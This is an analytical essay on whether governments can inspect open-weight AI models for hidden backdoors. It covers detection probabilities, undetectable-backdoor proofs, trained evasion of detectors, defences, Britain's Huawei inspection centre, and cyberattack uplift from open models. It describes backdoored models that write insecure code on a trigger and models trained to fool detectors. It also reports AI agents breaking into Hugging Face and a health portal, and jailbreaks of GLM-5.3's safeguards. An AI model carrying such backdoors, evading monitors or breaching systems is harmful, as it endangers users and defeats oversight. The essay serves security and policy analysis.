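Drug researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, explains that a side effect seen in none of a trial's *n* patients could still have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. A tester who sees nothing wrong in 3,000 runs can conclude only that the fault probably occurs less than once in 1,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could still give hundreds of bad answers in that time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that readers who see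 "zero events detected" should ask how thorough the methods were. For example, a tester who checks only whether a program runs won't notice that it lets strangers read users' messages.

This arithmetic works only if the test runs resemble real use. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in testing, the tester never sees the behaviour, however many prompts they run. If the trigger is a ministry's name that appears in one in a million ordinary prompts, random testing would take about three million prompts to find it, while a tester who thought to type the name might find it at once. If the trigger is a string of random characters, nobody will type it by chance.

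### From a clean result to a probability

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of models like the one under test have a backdoor, and that the search method never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have a backdoor. A method that detects 80% of backdoors flags 40 of them and passes the other 10 along with the 950 clean models. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 960 chance of having a backdoor, or about 1%. A method that detects only 30% flags 15 and passes 35, so the chance is 35 in 985, or about 3.6%.

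In general, if *q* is the chance of a backdoor before the search and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

| Chance of a backdoor before the search | After a clean result, if the method detects 30% | If it detects 80% | If it detects 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

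People who disagree about the starting chance will still disagree after the search. Someone as worried as Senator Cotton might start at 20%, and someone impressed by the lack of any known case might start at 1%. A clean result from the 80% method divides both estimates by roughly four or five, leaving the first person at 4.8% and the second at 0.2%.

Assuming no false alarms makes little difference when the result is clean. If the 80% method also wrongly flagged a tenth of clean models, the 1% in the example would rise only to 1.2%. But a positive result would be much less informative, because the method would flag 95 clean models along with the 40 backdoored ones.

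Real false alarm rates can be far worse. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a test on a model that wrote insecure code when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents. An auditor shown 36 of the model's outputs reported a hidden policy in all ten runs, but it also reported one in nine out of ten runs on a clean model. The auditor did much better when asked to name the trigger, naming the right one in nine runs on the backdoored model and never naming it for the clean one. The test covered only one pair of models, but it is another reason for inspectors to report a specific trigger instead of a general suspicion.

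Using several methods helps if they miss different backdoors. Three methods that each detect 30% of backdoors would together miss about 34% if their failures were unrelated, and a clean result from all three would lower the 5% chance of a backdoor to about 1.8%. But a saboteur who knew all three methods could try to design a backdoor that evades them all.

### The detection rate against a capable state

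The detection rate is therefore the number a government most needs and the hardest to find out. The high rates in published experiments come from backdoors that researchers planted, usually without trying to defeat a particular detector. A state that controlled a developer could run the published detectors on its model before release and adjust the model until it passed.

Khilar's attacks on the method for reading triggers from weights show how little effort it can take to evade a search. One attack was to train the backdoored models to keep the method's score low. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions. The method detected none of them, so a clean result would have left a 5% suspicion of a backdoor at 5%.

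Nobody has a collection of real state-made backdoors to test detectors on. A government could roughly estimate how often its detectors find backdoors by asking its own intelligence agency to plant some, with full knowledge of the detectors, and asking a separate team to find them. It could also keep some of its detectors secret so that a foreign saboteur could not test backdoors against them. But then allies and companies could not repeat the search and would have to trust the government's word.

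### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better detectors may not be enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient search, meaning one whose computing time stays manageable as models grow. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a company to build a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, which tells it how to change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it.

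One of their proofs shows that testers who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This holds for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of internet security also relies on.

Their other proof covers testers who have the weights and even the training data. It applies to only two simple kinds of model, and Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the focus on simple models as a trade-off for mathematical rigour. The proof also assumes that certain mathematical problems take impractically long to solve. Some of these involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers base encryption on similar problems. Nobody has proved that the problems are this hard, and the result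 would fail if someone found a fast way to solve them.

The difference between the two proofs supports open release. Black-box testing cannot rule out this sort of backdoor in any classifier, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved the same limit for only a few simple models when testers have the weights.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) later extended the white-box limit to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their result applies only if the developer scrambles the model with a cryptographic procedure before release, so that it works as before but nobody can make sense of its contents. They call their constructions "purely theoretical". DeepSeek and Moonshot publish ordinary weights, and an inspector would have good reason to distrust a scrambled model.

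Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for one class of networks with many layers. The weights of a backdoored network are statistically so close to those of an honestly trained one that no test of the weights can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. The proof that nobody can exploit the backdoor without the secret again relies on lattice problems.

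That class excludes today's language models, because it requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and a language model learns its first layer. It also limits how much the later layers can magnify or shrink a difference between two inputs. The backdoor only lets its owner make two very different inputs look almost the same to the network. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor could give stronger kinds of control or work in other types of network.

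Other researchers have moved closer to models that people use. According to Khilar, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the white-box limit to already trained image classifiers, including some that use the transformer design found in language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern networks but calls its claim of undetectability "conjectural". A full proof that a tampered model looks honest would require an exact description of how the weights of honestly trained networks are distributed. Nobody has that description, which also prevents a proof for a model like Kimi.

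No one has proved that an undetectable backdoor could be hidden in an ordinary open-weight language model, or that an inspector would find a backdoor if one were there.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues the opposite for backdoors that a saboteur plants only through the labels on training examples. If a model can learn the rule for its trigger from a set of examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not learn.

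This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an inspector who has found nothing has none. Kaneko accepts that the weights alone do not supply them. The proof also doesn't cover a saboteur who edits the weights directly. It is most useful after an attack, when the victim has recorded some inputs that triggered the backdoor and wants to find others.

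A secret trigger, such as a random string, also has a practical drawback for the saboteur, who must get it in front of the model, perhaps in an email that an AI agent will read. Each use may leave a copy in the victim's records. If the trigger is a ministry's name, the ministry's own staff will type it, but testers can guess it much more easily than a random string.

### Defences that do not require finding the backdoor

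People wash their hands without checking them for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison, which they credit to the computer scientist Or Zamir, to argue that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers correctly except on 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program calculate

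(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

The user repeats this with new values of *u* and takes the most common answer. The program never has to add *x* and *y* directly, so an error planted on that sum does no harm.

The researchers proved that similar methods work for some simple kinds of function, which they describe as preliminary evidence for real models. The methods need only a model's answers, so they would also work on a closed model. But nobody has an equivalent way to split a request for a secure login page into random pieces and add up the results.

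Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model to try to destroy any backdoor, but the results so far are poor, as they were with Anthropic's sleeper agents. When Khilar trained 17 small backdoored models on a full pass through clean data, the backdoors still worked 99% of the time. *IU* (2026) reports that three standard removal methods mostly reduced one backdoor's success rate by less than five percentage points. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a saboteur can make some backdoors survive further training.

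Finding the trigger makes removing the backdoor much easier. In six of Khilar's test designs, deleting the suspicious word from each prompt cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average, with no loss of accuracy. So searching is worthwhile even for a defender who would rather just clean the model.

Another approach is to check each input as it arrives, instead of searching the whole model beforehand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game in which a defender must decide whether a given input is the trigger. With unlimited computing, the defender's best chance of being right is roughly

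1 − *c* · *V* · ε

and never below one half. Here ε is the share of inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the original, *V* measures how many different patterns functions of that kind can fit, and *c* is a constant.

A small ε makes a backdoor hard to find by sampling, but according to the formula it also makes the trigger easier to recognise when it arrives. The defender can use the model's ordinary answers to predict what it should do with the new input, and a rare backdoor leaves almost all of those answers unaffected. Unfortunately, *V* is enormous for flexible models. Christiano and colleagues also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every program of manageable size. Their game requires the trigger to be random, while a real saboteur could choose it.

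In practice, detection looks better than in this worst case. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect AUC scores for separating inputs that trigger a backdoor from ordinary ones in language models, including one whose backdoor was designed to evade detectors that read internal activity. But these were laboratory backdoors, so the uncertainty about a capable state still applies.

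The most dependable defence is to limit what the model can do. In its guide to attacks on AI, NIST (2025) recommends treating models as "untrusted system components" and designing applications so that a malicious output does little damage. The isolation that blocked the upload in Cohere's test is an example. Such limits work whether the harmful output comes from a backdoor, an accident or a hijacking, and they work even if nobody detects the problem. But they can't stop a model from giving a false answer or writing flawed code.

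For those outputs, an organisation can compare models from unrelated developers. If a Chinese model and an American one normally agree about whether a piece of code is safe, but disagree when a particular ministry is the customer, someone should look at that code. This costs more, and models often disagree for innocent reasons. Models may also share a fault if one learned from the other's outputs. A user with an equally good trusted model may not need the suspect one, so the comparison makes most sense when a cheaper trusted model can check work it could not have done itself.

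### Does permanent publication deter sabotage?

A published model stays available to future inspectors because thousands of people may hold identical copies that the developer cannot recall. The developer of a closed model can replace a backdoored version and delete it. Supporters of open release can therefore argue that sabotage is riskier for the developer of a published model, because a backdoor that no test can find today may be detectable in five years. Bogdanov and colleagues make the underlying point that a malicious trainer may face consequences if anyone detects the tampering.

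The risk of exposure could add up over time. If new methods had a 10% chance each year of exposing a particular backdoor (an invented figure), the chance of exposure would be about 41% after five years and 65% after ten. There is some evidence that a later search could find a backdoor that an earlier one missed in the same file. In all eight of the models that Khilar trained to evade detection, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined. The method missed it only because of how it combined the rankings into a single answer. A version that listed several candidates would have found the trigger in every case, though Khilar did not measure how many false alarms it would raise.

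Publishing the weights also makes evidence of a backdoor more convincing. If a victim finds a strange input in its records, anyone with the same weights can run that input and see what the model does. This would work even for a backdoor that no earlier test of the weights could have revealed.

But finding a backdoor does not prove who planted it or why. NIST cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish backdoors from features that occur naturally in the data. It also notes that developers collect training text from so many websites that an outsider could buy an expired web address and post malicious examples there. A developer accused of sabotage could blame an accident or a third party, and might be telling the truth.

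Exposure may also come too late to matter. Companies often replace a model within months, and a state might get what it wanted long before anyone found the backdoor. A state that was saving a backdoor for a war would care little about its developers' reputations once the war began. Permanent publication also did not deter whoever planted the backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that Goldwasser and colleagues mention. It was a public standard for encryption before the backdoor came to light.

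The deterrent is probably strongest for a company like Alibaba, which publishes under its own name and has foreign customers to lose. It is much weaker for someone who uploads a modified version of Qwen from an anonymous account. The deterrent may also push a careful saboteur to target the developer's own online service instead, where outsiders have no permanent copy to examine. That would help people who run the published weights themselves, but it would not protect those who use the service.

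All of this requires someone to keep searching the models. Few people have a reason to scan a two-year-old model that nobody uses any more, and no government has published a search for backdoors even in current models. A government could strengthen the deterrent fairly cheaply by keeping a copy of every major release, announcing that it does so, and running each new detection method on the whole collection.

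## What happened when governments inspected foreign code before?

Britain spent about a decade inspecting network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied most of Britain's big phone and broadband firms. The inspectors found hundreds of flaws and got many of them fixed, but they could never fully vouch for the equipment. In July 2020, Britain gave up on inspecting most of Huawei's future products because of American sanctions. Microsoft and the Russian company Kaspersky have also shown their code to foreign governments.

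### The centre in Banbury

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. Under a 2010 agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015) explains that Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, but the staff's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

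After a parliamentary committee called for closer supervision, the British government set up the Oversight Board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and BT and Vodafone had seats. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, and repeatedly reported no major concerns.

The inspectors read Huawei's source code and tested the finished products, some alone and others in a replica of the network where an operator planned to use them. In 2019 the centre had about 39 staff and completed 42 product evaluations. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

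### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The Board's first three reports, through 2017, concluded that the centre had done its part to ensure that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". The *Annual Report 2018* lowered this to "only limited assurance", and the Board kept that verdict in 2019 and 2020. The *Annual Report 2021* found progress on particular faults but no overall improvement in quality.

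| Report | Verdict | Other main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sufficiently mitigated | The centre's technical work was of consistently high quality |
| 2016 | Sufficiently mitigated | Huawei's code was improving but still below good industry practice |
| 2017 | Sufficiently mitigated | Huawei had sent incomplete source code and could not rebuild a product consistently |
| 2018 | Limited assurance | Inspectors could rebuild one of four trial products |
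| 2019 | Limited assurance | Huawei had made no material progress on the earlier problems |
| 2020 | Limited assurance | Inspectors had matched eight product builds to their source code |
| 2021 | No overall improvement in quality | Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported |

The centre had been open for nearly eight years when the Board lowered its assessment. The Board did so because the inspectors had learned more about how Huawei made its software, not because Huawei's engineering had suddenly got worse. Some of what the inspectors learned also cast doubt on their own earlier work.

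### Was the inspected code running in the network?

A phone mast runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. An inspector who has read the source code still needs to know that the binary in the mast was built from it. The centre tried to check this by rebuilding products from their source code and comparing the results with the binaries that Huawei shipped from China. The Oversight Board called this "very challenging" in 2016.

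It soon emerged that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code. Huawei sent new packages with all of the code by December 2017, and the inspectors found that each contained more code than the version it replaced. Their earlier evaluations had therefore relied on incomplete copies.

Even with complete source code, inspectors could rarely reproduce Huawei's binaries. Huawei built its software with outdated tools, some of which could produce different results from the same code, on computers cluttered with leftovers from previous builds. After much work, Huawei and the centre produced a version of one broadband product's software that anyone with the source code could rebuild. A year later, the Oversight Board reported that no British operator had been able to install that version, because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks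 could not provide.

By the end of 2019 the inspectors had matched eight builds. Each match was still a special project, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, doubted that the company could keep it up. A match also shows only that the inspectors read the right code, which could still be full of flaws.

### What the inspectors found

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. One release of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

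Some of the source code was misleading. Programs often copy data from one part of memory to another, and a copy that does not check the size of the data can let an attacker take control. Huawei's own rules told programmers to use functions that make this check, but in places the code redefined a function with "SAFE" in its name so that it did no checking. The Oversight Board suspected that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". The inspectors also counted function calls in the binary and found that about 11% of the direct calls to memory-copying functions on one board went to unsafe versions.

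In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment that operators had to take extraordinary measures to contain. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major fault. The NCSC then made the company rewrite the code, and the Oversight Board later confirmed that Huawei had fixed all these flaws. Britain could insist on this because Huawei wanted to keep selling there.

NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe they resulted from interference by the Chinese state, but any capable attacker could exploit them. Huawei (2019) announced that the 2019 report confirmed its equipment "has no backdoors", which the Board had not concluded. NCSC's judgement covered only the defects the inspectors had found, and they could hardly rule out a hidden backdoor in products whose binaries they could not match to the source code.

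### Why Britain changed course in July 2020

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. The Banbury centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so it was listed too, and some of its testing tools arrived late. Huawei had stockpiled parts and replaced many American components with its own designs. In January 2020 NCSC still thought it could manage the risk from the Huawei equipment that connects customers to a network.

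On 15 May 2020 the American government extended its restrictions to chips that Huawei had designed itself, if their design or manufacture relied on controlled American technology. In a public summary of its analysis that July, NCSC explained that Huawei could therefore no longer legally send affected equipment, designs or binaries to its own evaluation centre. NCSC hoped to solve this by moving the centre into a separate company.

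Huawei had to redesign its products, which was a harder problem. It could rebuild them around other companies' chips, but NCSC was not confident that Huawei could do so securely, given the company's record. Or it could find a way to make chips without American tools, which NCSC said would normally take decades. The inspectors would then have had to check the new tools as well as the equipment, and the centre could not hire enough people for that. NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the redesigned equipment would be "extremely challenging" and perhaps impossible.

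NCSC therefore stopped covering Huawei's redesigned 5G equipment, so operators could not use it under existing policy. The government announced that Huawei would be out of Britain's 5G networks by 2027. NCSC kept covering equipment that predated the new American rule. It also agreed to try to inspect redesigned fibre broadband equipment for a transitional period, because excluding Huawei would have left only one established supplier.

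Some inspection continued after the sanctions. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company that Huawei still owned indirectly but that was not on the Entity List. It completed 24 product evaluations that year, despite the pandemic. Britain did stop trying to vouch for most of Huawei's future products, but not because of any newly discovered flaw.

The decision was also partly about supply. NCSC expected Washington to keep tightening the rules until they worked, so even a successful redesign might have left British operators without supplies or support. But NCSC acknowledged that supply problems alone would not have undermined the inspection arrangements. Those arrangements failed for new products because even "limited assurance" had depended on years of work on the old ones.

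AI developers replace their products much faster than Huawei did, even though no sanctions force them to. When a company trains a new model from scratch, an inspector can reuse the tests but has to check whether the earlier findings still hold.

### Kaspersky and Microsoft

Kaspersky, which makes antivirus software, opened its first "transparency centre" in Zurich in 2018. Governments and business customers can examine its source code and updates there. They can also rebuild the software to check that it matches what customers receive, a step that had proved difficult with Huawei.

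In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and from late September the company could no longer update the copies that customers already had. The department based its decision on the Russian government's legal power over Kaspersky and on the deep access that antivirus software has to a computer, rather than on a flaw in the code. Kaspersky objected that it had offered to let an independent party verify its products, but the department had decided that nothing short of a ban would be enough.

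The department had a point about the limits of inspection. Antivirus software updates itself constantly, and inspectors reading the current code cannot tell what Moscow might order the company to add in a later update. The same worry applies to a Chinese developer's online service, but much less to downloaded weights.

Microsoft's Government Security Program, which began in 2003, lets governments examine the source code of Windows and other products under confidentiality agreements. Russia and China both joined in the first year, so rivals of the United States could inspect the software without Microsoft publishing its code. Even with this access, China was not content to depend on Microsoft, and in 2014 it barred Windows 8 from new government computers.

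### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The inspectors in Banbury could read Huawei's source code, which gave them a great advantage over anyone examining an AI model. They could find the line that gave an unsafe function a safe name and ask Huawei to change it. A model's weights contain no such line, so examining them is more like examining a binary without its source code. It is harder still, because engineers at least know exactly what each instruction in a binary does.

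But published weights are what users run, so an inspector does not have to prove that they match something else. Comparing the hashes of two copies takes minutes, whereas Huawei and the centre spent years trying to match source code to binaries. Matching is a problem only for derivative models and the developer's own service. A developer also cannot easily give one government an incomplete copy of a model that everyone else can download.

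Governments can also share test results more easily for open models than they could for Huawei's equipment. If Japan tests GLM-5.3, Britain can use the results for its own identical copy. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each of them. Huawei said they all belonged to a global product line, but the Oversight Board had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on tests done abroad.

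For an AI model, the equivalent of the matching problem would be showing that the weights came from the training data the developer describes, and open release does not help with that.

### Inspection without public release

Britain inspected Huawei's code without the company publishing it, and in some ways its access was better than having a downloaded copy. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2018, NCSC officials picked a software component and had queries run on Huawei's live development database. They found that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions of that component, including some with known vulnerabilities. An AI inspector with similar access could search the training data for planted examples and question the engineers who chose them.

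A government can require a supplier that wants to sell in its market to let it inspect a model privately. This may be the only way to inspect closed models such as ByteDance's Doubao. It also avoids giving the model to everyone else, including attackers.

However, the inspectors depend on the supplier. Huawei was often late delivering equipment the centre had requested. In December 2020 the letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and staff expired, and Huawei was slow to renew it. A contractual problem that year also limited which products NCSC could choose to examine. None of this did much damage, according to the Oversight Board, but a less cooperative company could have obstructed the work far more. Other countries also had to trust Britain's results because they could not repeat the tests.

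Governments may find it harder to use market power against the developer of an open-weight model. Huawei needed British operators to buy its equipment, while a British company can download Kimi without Moonshot's involvement. A government could still require a developer to provide access to training data before it can sell paid AI services or win public contracts. The developer might refuse, or the Chinese government might forbid it to agree.

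Small countries would have the most trouble getting private access to foreign models. DeepSeek would have had little reason to build an inspection centre in Estonia, but Estonia's intelligence service could study R1 as soon as the company published it.

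## Does open release arm attackers more than it helps inspectors?

When DeepSeek published R1, criminals and hostile intelligence services could download it as easily as Estonia's intelligence service could. Governments therefore have to weigh the benefits of inspection against uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone who wants to do harm. The evidence that open models can help attackers, at least with cyberattacks, became much stronger during 2026.

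### What an attacker gains from a download

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, tighten its filters and withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently, because people can copy the model and run it on private systems. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that doing this to GLM-5.3 takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200.

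Attackers and inspectors want much the same things from a downloaded copy. A criminal would want what CAISI's testers wanted, which was a model that would not change and a way to run prompts without the developer seeing them.

China's own state hackers probably gain little from open release, since they could presumably use DeepSeek's models even if the company kept them closed. CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Chinese models are evidently useful for espionage, but the group could probably have run this campaign without published weights.

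North Korea and criminal gangs have more to gain from open release, because a foreign company can refuse to serve them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned Korean-language accounts that were using ChatGPT to develop malware and steal passwords. A company can't ban a group from a model the group has downloaded and runs itself. An's *North Korean Hacker Kim Sukki Launches AI-Powered Attack* (2026) reports that Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to North Korean military intelligence, is now building AI systems on its own computers.

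### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the best-known version of the objection in a company statement on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he worries about more capable ones, wherever they come from, because developers cannot easily add safeguards to them, monitor their use or withdraw them.

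Amodei ranks this danger second. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he says that risk doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights.

He does not ask for a ban on open models. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He asks for three other measures:

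- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of protecting its own business, a charge Amodei rejects. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that, because Anthropic sells its models to the US government and military, its complaint is really about capability "in the wrong state's hands". That is a fair criticism of a company that bases its case on safety, but a government concerned with national security would draw the same distinction between states.

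### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, using a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11. The strongest American models averaged step 28.5, and the best of them completed the full attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

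K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker with a private copy can keep trying. If the true rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

Real networks should be harder to attack than the test network. The testers gave K3 its initial access, the network contained a deliberate route for the attack, and nobody was defending it. Setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model, whereas repeated attempts on a real company might alert its staff. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it a way in.

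K3 did worse on ExploitBench, which tests how well models write attack code. The most serious result is running code of the attacker's choosing, and K3 did not achieve it on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest American models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

A criminal could not get those results just by signing up for the American models, because the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers face. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A weaker open model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed one.

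Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, is considerably more capable. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic, their employer, had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of its skill at building attacks. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

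Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Testers other than Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also found a large advance. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, and it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score in the Japanese institute's corrected test. In tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had found for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

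These tests show what a model can do largely by itself. None of them directly measures uplift, which is the difference between what a person can do with the model and without it. A model might save an expert a few days but let a novice do something they couldn't do before.

### The breaches at South Korean banks

Someone broke into a series of South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) reports that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, including about 25,000 Shinhan Bank customers. President Lee Jae Myung said it was now "possible to use AI to hack with ease even without specialized skills".

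The House committees call the attacks an early warning about Chinese open models. Most of what is known about the AI used in them comes from CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that tests networks for weaknesses. ARTEX sends its requests to a separate AI model, and Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that it works with ChatGPT and Claude as well as DeepSeek.

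The main model in this case was DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

It is much less clear that open weights made the attacks possible. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek" through a company that resells access to AI models. The reseller may have run the published weights itself, or it may have passed requests on to DeepSeek's own service, which would exist even if DeepSeek published no weights. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker is a Chinese speaker with a financial motive, and as of 8 October nobody had confirmed the attacker's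 identity.

No one knows how far the attacker would have got without these models. V4.1-Flash is much less capable than frontier models, which suggests that the banks' defences mattered at least as much as the AI. The chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas" (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Still, an attacker who can send an agent against many banks at once needs only a few to have weak defences.

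The case is good evidence that criminals use Chinese models for real attacks, but it gives little indication of how much of the damage would have been avoided if the weights had stayed private.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Supporters of open release reply that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models.

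Z.ai's figures show the model is useful for defence, but Z.ai did that work before publishing the weights. Anthropic's partners had likewise used the closed Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Restricted access can therefore help some defenders without helping attackers at the same time.

Many defenders may not get that access. The security researcher Joshua Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most defenders were denied Mythos while attackers were about to get nearly equivalent open models. He expected a black market to develop in access to such models. A hospital or a small foreign bank is unlikely to be on an American company's list of trusted partners, but it can download GLM-5.3.

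After finding a flaw, defenders still have to write a fix and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer without the fix. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and expects the imbalance to be worst in biology. He fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas preparing a defence would take years even in the best case.

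Biology is the strongest reason not to assume that the two sides gain equally. For cyberattacks, whether open release helps more than it hurts probably depends on the target. A large software company with its own security team may gain more from GLM-5.3 than it loses, but a regional bank with old systems probably does not.

### How much of the harm is extra?

Closed models cause harm too. The industry letter in favour of open weights says closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed. Australia says an OpenAI agent also breached a government health statistics portal in June.

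Monitoring by developers is far from perfect. CrowdStrike reconstructed the South Korean attacks from files that the attacker had left unprotected online, not from a warning by an AI company. But OpenAI could at least ban the malware developers it caught, while Z.ai cannot stop anyone from using a copy of GLM-5.3 on their own computer.

What matters, therefore, is how much harm a release adds to what attackers could already do. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June 2026, when an American export-control order led it to switch off two of its models worldwide. It objected that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web points out that supporters of open weights made much the same argument a month later.

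The argument that a new model adds little risk if GPT-5.5 can already do the same things is stronger for Anthropic's models than for open ones. GPT-5.5 is closed, so OpenAI can restrict what customers do with it. A downloaded model with the same capability has no such restriction, so its release gives attackers something new even if it is no more capable than GPT-5.5.

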